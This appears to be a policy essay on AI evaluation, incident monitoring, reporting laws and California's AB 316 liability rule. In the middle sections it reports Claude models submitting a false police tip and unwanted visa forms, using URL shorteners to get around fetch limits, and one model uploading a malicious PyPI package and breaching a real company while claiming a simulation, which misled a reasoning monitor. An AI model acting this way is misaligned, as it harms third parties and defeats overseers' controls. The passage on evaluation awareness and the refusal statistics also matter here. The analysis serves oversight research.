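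Patching old flaws would be worthwhile even if AISI's test had been completely misleading, because it also stops human criminals with ordinary tools. After the test, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. It had given similar warnings before the result came out. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers could now find at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming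 months, warns cyber chief*).

The two measures are likely to work for different lengths of time. Many of the attackers the NCSC described were using cheap open models, which anyone can run without a company's permission. If open models catch up with Astra, restricting Astra will have done little more than delay attackers. Patching will still help then, although only against flaws that someone has already found. Since the Astra models did well without a planted flaw, organisations also need ways to detect intruders and limit the damage they do. How much to spend on this depends on how capable the next models will be, and two deflationists could easily disagree about that.

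### The ceiling and the floor

AISI measured what the models could do at their best, with no safeguards and plenty of time. Researchers call this the *ceiling* of a model's performance. The *floor* is what a user can count on every time. The two can be very far apart. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, then over k tries

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

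chance of success every time = p^k

| Success rate on one try | At least once in ten tries | All ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 98% | Almost 100% | 82% |

The top row shows the success rate of the first Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. An attacker who can try ten times with such a model is nearly as dangerous as one whose model never fails, unless the early failures alert somebody. But no hospital would trust its appointment records to an agent that succeeded three times in ten. Tests for dangerous abilities therefore have to measure the best a model can do, while tests for tools that people depend on have to measure the worst.

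Most benchmarks measure neither very well, because they report the average over single tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a floor test built at Google. Its title plays on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Each new question tested one simple skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. It had to be easy to explain, need no expertise and make a failure look absurd. At least one of five recent models also had to have got it wrong in four tries. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

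The researchers then wrote variations on each question, changing the names or the layout but keeping the logic. Four people tried each original question without tools, and it stayed in the exam only if at least three of them solved it. After further checks, the exam had 544 questions in 136 families of four.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The main score is stricter. It estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, yet it would get at least one of the sixteen answers wrong in about one family in thirteen, on questions that typically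 took people about a minute.

If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A user who asks again may catch an inconsistent answer, but won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

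About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People found the image questions easiest and had more trouble with logic and arithmetic, while the models did best at mathematics and worst at vision. More reasoning time didn't help the models much with images. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, as in the riddle of the surgeon.

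The exam shows that a high average can hide consistent failures, and that people's own experience is a poor guide to where those failures are. Anyone who uses an LLM to read charts or scanned forms therefore has reason to check its work, whether or not they consider it intelligent. The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than LLMs. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, which was lower than the best models' scores on a single try, and nobody asked the volunteers to answer sixteen times. The questions were also chosen from those that models had already failed, so the scores don't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

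People with the expansive view and deflationists both need ceiling tests and floor tests. The public depends on OpenAI's safeguards, for example, so they need a floor test even though the danger they guard against shows up in a ceiling test. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded, and a determined attacker will try more than once. Models can also refuse too readily. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time on Humanity's First Exam, where every question is harmless, and this lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

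It is better to choose a test based on the decision that depends on it, since evidence is useful when it could change what someone does. A government deciding who may use a model for security research needs to know the most the model can do. A hospital deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised would learn almost nothing from Zero Energy, because it needs to know how the agent performs at its worst.

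### Research without an answer key

The people running both tests knew in advance what success would look like. Much valuable work isn't like that, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. They use a project called CRUX to find the limits of what AI can do on long, messy tasks. They include AI research because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate it.

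*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes the method, called a *shadow evaluation*. Researchers give an AI agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's attempt. The agent can't have learned the answer from the paper because it hasn't been published, and the graders know the problem well. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference for blind review, but conference reviewers are overworked and their verdicts vary widely.

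CRUX used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI research conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the graders clearly rejected both resulting papers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were judging a machine's attempt at their own problem, and may have been hard on approaches that differed from theirs. CRUX released their reviews and the agents' logs, so outsiders can judge whether the rejections were fair. A larger problem is that a rejected paper is weaker evidence of what an agent can't do than a successful break-in is of what a model can do, because the agent may only have needed more time or better tools. CRUX finished this work in August, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and plans to repeat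 it regularly with newer models.

People with opposite forecasts should both want this test. Those who expect AI to automate research soon would get a warning when the rejections stop, and those who think LLMs can only do what a machine can check could be proved right by a harder test than a set of trick questions.

### Whether a test measures what people think it does

Critics often say that benchmarks have poor construct validity, and sometimes the fault is simply that the official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 questions correctly would lose about a sixth of the marks, and a model that scored much higher than that physicist would have to be repeating the mistakes.

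More often, the questions are fine but the setting is artificial. Researchers isolate a test from the outside world so that they can run it safely and score it automatically, but this removes much of what makes real work difficult. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the paper that introduced CRUX, recommends giving agents real tasks instead. The first CRUX task was to build a mobile app and publish it in an app store. Real tasks bring different problems, and the paper found that almost every earlier test of this kind lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a proper account of costs. A government institute also can't let a model attack a real company as a test, so some abilities will always need a simulation.

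Construct validity depends on the conclusion as much as on the test. Zero Energy is good evidence that a model can take over a carefully built network when it starts with some access and nobody is watching, but poor evidence that the model could rob a bank. AISI can narrow the gap, and plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold. Most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam were visual, so a deflationist who cites it to show that LLMs can't reason overreaches as much as someone who cites Zero Energy to show that a model could rob a bank.

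### Tests that models outgrow

Researchers call a test *saturated* when every good model scores 100% on it, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. Tests now saturate quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Zero Energy was meant to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. A government might reasonably ask why it should pay for five months of work on a test that is useful only once.

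One answer is to keep renewing the tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that when ExploitBench was rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. The new version could again be used to distinguish between models. The low score also suggests that the old version had overstated what Astra could do with unfamiliar flaws, although the newer flaws may have been harder. Kelly and colleagues expect that floor tests will also need renewing as people rely on AI for harder tasks. They have kept about 80% of their questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

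A range remains useful after models begin to solve it, because time and cost still vary. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy was already at the maximum, but the median cost fell by 61% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost helps in estimating how many criminals could afford an attack.

A danger test can be useful without ranking models. If a government has decided in advance to restrict access once a model can break into a hardened network, the first model to succeed gives it the information it needs. The problem is having no harder test ready for the next decision. A range takes five months to build and major models come out only a few months apart, so AISI would need to start on each new range well before models solve the current one.

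### Models that recognise a test

Tests are less informative if models behave differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Despite the name, this doesn't require a mind, so it isn't a problem only for people with the expansive view. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An LLM that has learned from many examples of tests could likewise respond to features that tests share, such as a fictional company with no real employees.

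How much this weakens a test depends on the result. A model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks unless it finds a way to cheat on the task, so AISI's finding that the Astra models can break into Zero Energy stands even if they recognised the range as a simulation. A failure would have been weaker evidence that they lacked the ability, because a model might hold back when it detects a test. In alignment tests, misbehaviour is credible evidence even when the model has every sign that someone is watching, but good behaviour under the same conditions is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

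Zero Energy was a test of ability, so it can't show whether the models would attack a real company without being told to. Better disguised tests can help answer that, although a developer can never be sure that the disguise worked. OpenAI requires a model to pass alignment tests before using it internally, and monitors full records of what its models do, including their written reasoning. These records show how a model behaves on real work, where there is no test for it to recognise.

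## Monitoring and incident reports: Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Records of what a model does help only if somebody reads them in time. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described things that Claude models had done on real websites without anyone at the company wanting them to. The report sorts them into four groups. Claude had

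- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms that it should not have submitted;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee; and
- used URL shorteners, services that give a web page a second, shorter address, to get past limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. The best-documented incidents involved forms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, none of which the government had processed. In one test, Anthropic had told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Claude submitted the form anyway several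 times because, according to Anthropic, it expected another confirmation page.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The case that drew the most attention came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for help with unsolved homicides. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information, that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and that the police should get in touch.

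The page contained no description of a killer, and Claude left the name and contact fields blank. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline:

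| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip, and the notification email goes to spam | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs and ends the test | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 8 | Anthropic and the police meet, and officers find the tip in their records | 82 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report and the police respond | 83 |

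No one at the department had read the tip, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which vets tips before detectives see them. Anthropic found the tip only because it had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July. The company started with cybersecurity tests and left tasks it considered lower-risk, such as this one, until last.

The police credited their own human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, but called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. The police also asked technology companies to take every appropriate step to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

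Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. Novaknown objects that the company knew enough on September 28 to shut the test down. The criticism is fair, because only the police could check whether anyone was acting on the tip. Anthropic knew for nine days that the witness was invented, but it could not have known that the email was unread.

The spam filter also barely counts as a safeguard, because it checks whether a message looks like junk. A real witness who left the contact fields blank might have ended up in the same folder. If the email had reached the ordinary inbox, the department would have depended on its reviewers to notice that the witness did not exist.

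After finding the tip, Anthropic added a validation step to future tests of this kind. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

### Two descriptions of the same events

The incident can be described as a malfunction of software with too much access, without assuming that Claude intended anything. On this description, Anthropic connected a text generator to the live web, asked it to perform tasks on arbitrary pages and wrote an incomplete list of prohibitions. The program generated a plausible entry for a form, as it would have for an online order, and a second program submitted it.

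The other description is that an agent worked around its instructions. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in the report to what it calls "persistence", where Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Claude's use of URL shorteners fits this description well, because its tool would not fetch certain pages and Claude found a route that the tool did not block.

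The Philadelphia tip fits the first description better. Claude had no restriction to work around, and Anthropic says the model seems only to have been producing example content. But in the company's more serious incidents, it can be hard to tell which description fits.

In a September assessment, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Each model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

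Anthropic had disclosed this incident and two others on July 30 and called them closer to operational failures. It said Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos placed the incidents in the same category as an earlier break-in by an OpenAI test agent. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar had called that break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

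Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its mind. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two forms of misalignment: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. It also regrets relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

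The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise allowed this, because the company shared the fictional target's name. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model first concluded it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. In reruns, it usually kept going.

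A deflationist can accept these experiments as ordinary debugging, in which engineers change the input and watch the output. Either description supports the conclusion that Mythos 5 was not very sensitive to signs that its target was real. Anthropic combines the two accounts in its advice. It says that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, and also that Claude should behave well when such barriers fail.

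The table lists the safeguards that each description supports.

| Safeguard | If software malfunctioned | If an agent worked around its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the system can reach | A fault can't damage what the program can't touch | The agent has fewer routes around a restriction |
| Keep complete logs | Engineers can trace the fault | Investigators can see everything the agent tried |
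| Detect and block harmful actions as they happen | A bad command never runs | The agent gets no chance to try another route |
| Tell affected people promptly | They can undo the damage | They can undo the damage |
| Train the model to stop when blocked | Training is how developers repair this kind of software | The agent learns to respect limits |
| Use a simpler tool where one will do | Simple software has fewer ways to fail | A weaker reason, since a simple tool can't replace a capable agent |
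| Find out what the model believed | No reason | Its beliefs may predict what it does next |

Only the last safeguard depends on one description of Claude, though the two sides could still put different amounts of effort into the others. Someone who sees Claude as an agent would want testers to spend more time trying to defeat each barrier, because they expect the model to try too. Why models work around instructions at all is a question for alignment research.

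### Safety as a property of the whole system

The fullest case for these safeguards that assumes nothing about machine minds comes from *system safety*, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in aircraft, power plants and other systems that rely on software. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies the discipline to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a brief responding to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI.

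Dobbe's main claim is that safety belongs to the whole system, not to the model alone. That system includes the software, the people who operate it, their instructions, the organisation they work for and the surroundings in which they use it. He draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who warns against confusing safety with reliability. A reliable part can belong to an unsafe system, as when someone uses accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. Flying can be safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

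This explains the Philadelphia case better than looking for a faulty part does. Claude produced the kind of text the task called for, the form accepted it, and the email system sorted it. Each part arguably did its job, yet the police received false evidence about a murder. Training Claude to write better example content would have made the false tip more convincing.

Dobbe also objects to calling harm "unintended" when the developer could have foreseen it. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot how a model fails, so the people who build and deploy it should take responsibility for preventing those failures. Anthropic's report has "unintended" in its title, even though a model that performs tasks on random web pages will eventually fill in a form that somebody reads. One such test had already produced a visa application in May.

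Leveson describes a "curse of flexibility", in which software has no physical limits, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should do. Dobbe considers large AI models the extreme case. His conclusion is more radical than his premises. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests that people should build simpler systems for many critical uses.

That is good advice for a power station, but as a general rule it leaves out the benefits people would lose. A general agent is useful because it can do tasks nobody planned for, which is also why nobody can list all its hazards beforehand. People who expect large benefits from such agents will want to contain them rather than give them up. Dobbe's argument also supports containment, so people who reject his conclusion can still use it.

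System safety is harder to apply to the URL shorteners. Engineers can design a barrier against every failure they have thought of, but here the model found a gap they had missed. Dobbe could fairly call a restriction with a gap badly designed, but that doesn't help anyone find the next gap, so designers need to test their barriers against the model as well as analyse them on paper.

### Searching hundreds of millions of records

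Keeping logs takes much less work than reviewing them. For its July report, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while assembling records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, the company found transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, including evidence of a fourth break-in that dated from January.

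Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to do this review, so companies will have to rely on AI to monitor AI.

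A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught them, but one that read Claude's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that checks which addresses a model contacts and what it uploads would be harder to mislead, whatever one thinks the reasoning represents.

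Monitors also miss behavior they weren't designed to detect. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the random-website test gave Claude internet access on purpose, so a form submission would presumably not have triggered the classifier. Anthropic published the results of its large search on September 9 and found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later.

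### What the law requires companies to report

Anthropic published these incidents voluntarily. Three laws make some reports compulsory, although New York's is not yet in force.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
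| EU AI Act | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company establishes that an incident has occurred |

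SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires a report of any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds;
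- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Philadelphia tip meets none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, and the tip deceived the police rather than Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 may also be too small for the law to cover. The tip might still not have qualified if Claude had named a real person and the police had arrested them, because a wrongful arrest is not in itself a bodily injury. Amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, and it now defines an incident in much the same way, so it probably would not have covered the tip either.

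The EU's duty applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not cover the unread message in Philadelphia.

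A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets reporting deadlines ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which might well cover what Mythos 5 did through PyPI. The same incident would be unlikely to count in California, since it injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight.

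Most of these triggers concern harm, so they don't presuppose any view of the system's mind. The exception is California's clause on deception. Someone who holds the deflationary view, or a company's lawyers, could argue that software can't deceive anybody. A company would also probably struggle to determine whether a model had been deceptive within 15 days, let alone 72 hours. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic took 41 days to move from "operational failures" to "misalignment", and even then it had only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

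Lawmakers could avoid the problem by describing the behaviour. A report would be due whenever a model's output gave its developer false information about what the model was doing, and that false information stopped a control from working. People could apply this test to a transcript whether or not they consider the model intelligent.

The deadlines would have helped little in the Philadelphia incident even if the laws had covered it. They start when a company discovers an incident, so the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. The nine days Anthropic took after discovery would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. These laws also contain no general duty to tell the people affected, as data breach laws commonly do. The police in Philadelphia would not have learned from a report to an office in Sacramento that they should ignore the tip. Liability law determines whether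 victims can claim compensation.

### Unread reports and narrow definitions

One objection to mandatory reporting is that nobody will act on the reports. The tip, for example, reached the correct department through the correct form and stayed unread for 81 days. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to review companies' reports, but a review may not lead to a response. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Secrecy keeps useful details from criminals, which is partly why Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a report changed anything.

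An adaptive plan that sets the response to each kind of report in advance would reduce the problem. For example, three reports in one year that models got around the same kind of restriction could trigger an inspection. Without such a rule, more reports may accumulate without leading to any action.

The other common objection is that companies define incidents narrowly. Anthropic's instructions prohibited "destructive" submissions, but the model's task could apparently include a false witness statement without breaking them. The company also decided which tests were low-risk enough to check last and judged the impact to be minimal. Its judgment may be right, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it will report and when, and has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. These steps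 are useful, but they depend on the company's continued willingness.

The laws have a similar fault, because they mostly require reports only after serious harm. A near miss can reveal the same weakness before anyone gets hurt, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. In the case of the false tip, a model sent invented evidence to the police, its developer failed to notice for ten weeks, and only a spam filter blocked the message. A law that covers only deaths and billion-dollar losses would not require anyone to report this.

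Broader triggers would bring in more reports, which would be more likely to go unread. One compromise is for companies to report serious harm urgently and submit a brief monthly list of cases in which a model took an unauthorised action on a system outside the company. The lists would need a common format so that a small staff or a program could search them for patterns.

A duty to report incidents once a company discovers them also gives companies a reason not to look. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and then reviewed its low-risk tests, and a week of headlines about a fake murder tip followed. A competitor that hadn't searched would have had no incident to report. Reporting laws therefore need to require monitoring too, with outside auditors checking that the company keeps its logs and that its monitors catch planted examples. An auditor could have tested Anthropic's monitoring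 by submitting a false statement through a dummy police form and timing how long the company took to notice.

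## Liability: California's ban on blaming the AI

If the Philadelphia police had arrested someone because of Claude's false tip, that person might have sued Anthropic. The company could have argued that the AI acted on its own, since nobody there wrote the tip or wanted Claude to send it. California law has barred defendants from using that defense since January 2026.

The excuse may sound more plausible to someone with the expansive view, who thinks an AI agent makes its own decisions. To a deflationist, it sounds like blaming a tool. California's legislators ruled out the excuse without deciding which view of AI is right.

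### One sentence in the Civil Code

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, applies to every kind of civil lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule binds a hospital that uses an AI agent as much as the company that built the agent.

AB 316 defines AI by what it does: an AI is an engineered or machine-based system that varies in autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that affect physical or virtual surroundings. The definition doesn't mention understanding or consciousness. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the definition covers everything from search engines to the most advanced models.

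A company's lawyers would gain very little by arguing that an LLM only predicts tokens, so it doesn't "infer" anything and isn't AI under the law. A system too simple to infer anything is also too simple to have acted autonomously, so the company would be left trying to blame ordinary software.

AB 316 states that defendants may still present any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason to reject or reduce a claim even if the facts alleged are true. They may also offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether another "person or entity" was partly at fault.

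### A claim from duty to damages

Suppose an AI agent deletes a week of appointments at a hospital in California. One patient was due to have her heart medication adjusted, but nobody calls her, and eleven days later she has a heart attack. She sues the agent's developer for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of the bill, goes through a similar case about a self-driving car. The patient has to prove four things:

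1. *Duty.* The developer owed her reasonable care. It sold the agent to hospitals, so it knew patients would depend on it.
2. *Breach.* The developer didn't take that care. She shows that it skipped the tests its own engineers had recommended for conflicting calendar entries.
3. *Causation.* The breach was a substantial factor in her injury, and an injury of this kind was foreseeable.
4. *Damages.* She lost $500,000 in medical bills and wages.

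If she had ignored a letter asking her to confirm the appointment, the jury could reduce the award by her share of the blame. At 10%, she would receive $450,000.

Without AB 316, the developer could dispute the third step by calling the agent's decision to delete the records an independent cause. If a careless driver bruises a man's arm and lightning strikes the man on the way to the doctor, the driver doesn't have to pay for the lightning injury. The developer would compare the agent's decision to the lightning.

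| The developer's argument | Allowed under AB 316? |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the records on its own | No |
| We tested the agent as carefully as a reasonable company would | Yes, because it disputes the breach |
| She would have had the heart attack anyway | Yes, because it disputes causation |
| The hospital ignored our instruction to have a person approve deletions | Yes, because it concerns someone else's fault |
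| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete records | Probably, but the courts will have to decide how far it goes |

The last argument is difficult because autonomy and unpredictability are closely related. The legislature's analysts wrote that the bill aimed to stop companies from arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A good lawyer will therefore avoid the word "autonomous" and argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the behaviour.

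A sensible court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Nobody could have predicted the exact words of the Philadelphia tip, but Anthropic could have foreseen that its test would send somebody false information. Published incident reports also make it harder for the next company to claim it had no warning.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because the patient still has to prove that the developer was careless. If the developer wasn't, she loses her negligence claim, however independently the agent acted.

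### A defence that nobody had won with

Legislators knew that the argument they were banning had rarely been raised. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), California Senate Judiciary Committee staff reported that they knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. According to the final analysis, no court had tested it. Companies had relied on other defences, such as free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

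The closest example came from Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline's policy was on a page the chatbot linked to. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

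In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website. The decision is well known for the phrase "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument about its chatbot. The Senate committee quoted a news report that attributed those words to Air Canada.

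The case is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in another country and the airline barely argued the point. But it shows how hard the argument would be to win on either view of AI. If a chatbot is software, the airline published false information on its own website. If it is more like an employee, the airline would generally still be liable, as employers are for what their staff tell customers at work.

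Employers can sometimes escape liability for things employees do outside their jobs. The Assembly privacy committee's staff wondered whether the owner of a "rogue" AI might try the same argument. AB 316 would probably block that argument, since it amounts to saying that the AI acted on its own.

The bill's sponsors wanted to settle the question before companies could spend years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute argued in *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to California's governor, that without the bill, injured people would have nobody to sue, because an AI has no bank account or insurance, and developers would have less reason to be careful. The institute had earlier told legislators that courts took 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product rules as a corner store.

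### What the business groups feared

TechNet, an association of technology executives, warned that the bill would create strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it wasn't careless. The privacy committee's staff replied that the bill didn't change the grounds for liability. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that it wouldn't make any plaintiff's case easier to prove.

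TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce raised a better objection in June 2025. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system worked. A developer might need that evidence to show, for instance, that a user had switched off a safeguard. The legislature responded on September 2 by adding the list of preserved defences. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents that day. Eight days later, the institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

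Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, had complained that the bill put "the cart before the horse" by banning a defense before anyone had worked out how to divide responsibility among the maker of a model, the company that builds an app on it and the person who uses the app. AB 316 does leave that question open, but that is a reason to pass a further law, and companies lose little from the ban if the excuse had no merit.

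People supported the bill for very different reasons. The privacy committee's staff wrote that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools", and that even the most advanced generative AI could not go beyond its training data. The second claim is hard to defend now that the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. The Children's Advocacy Institute quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that superhumanly smart AI would kill everyone on Earth. This support fits Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The staff's error about capability didn't damage the law, because the rule doesn't depend on what AI can do.

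AB 316 is therefore robust, but its effect is probably small. If courts would have rejected the excuse anyway, the law mostly saves legal fees. The benefit would be larger if even one important court might otherwise have accepted it.

### Liability without carelessness

Under *strict product liability*, the victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Companies that sell AI have disputed whether it is a product.

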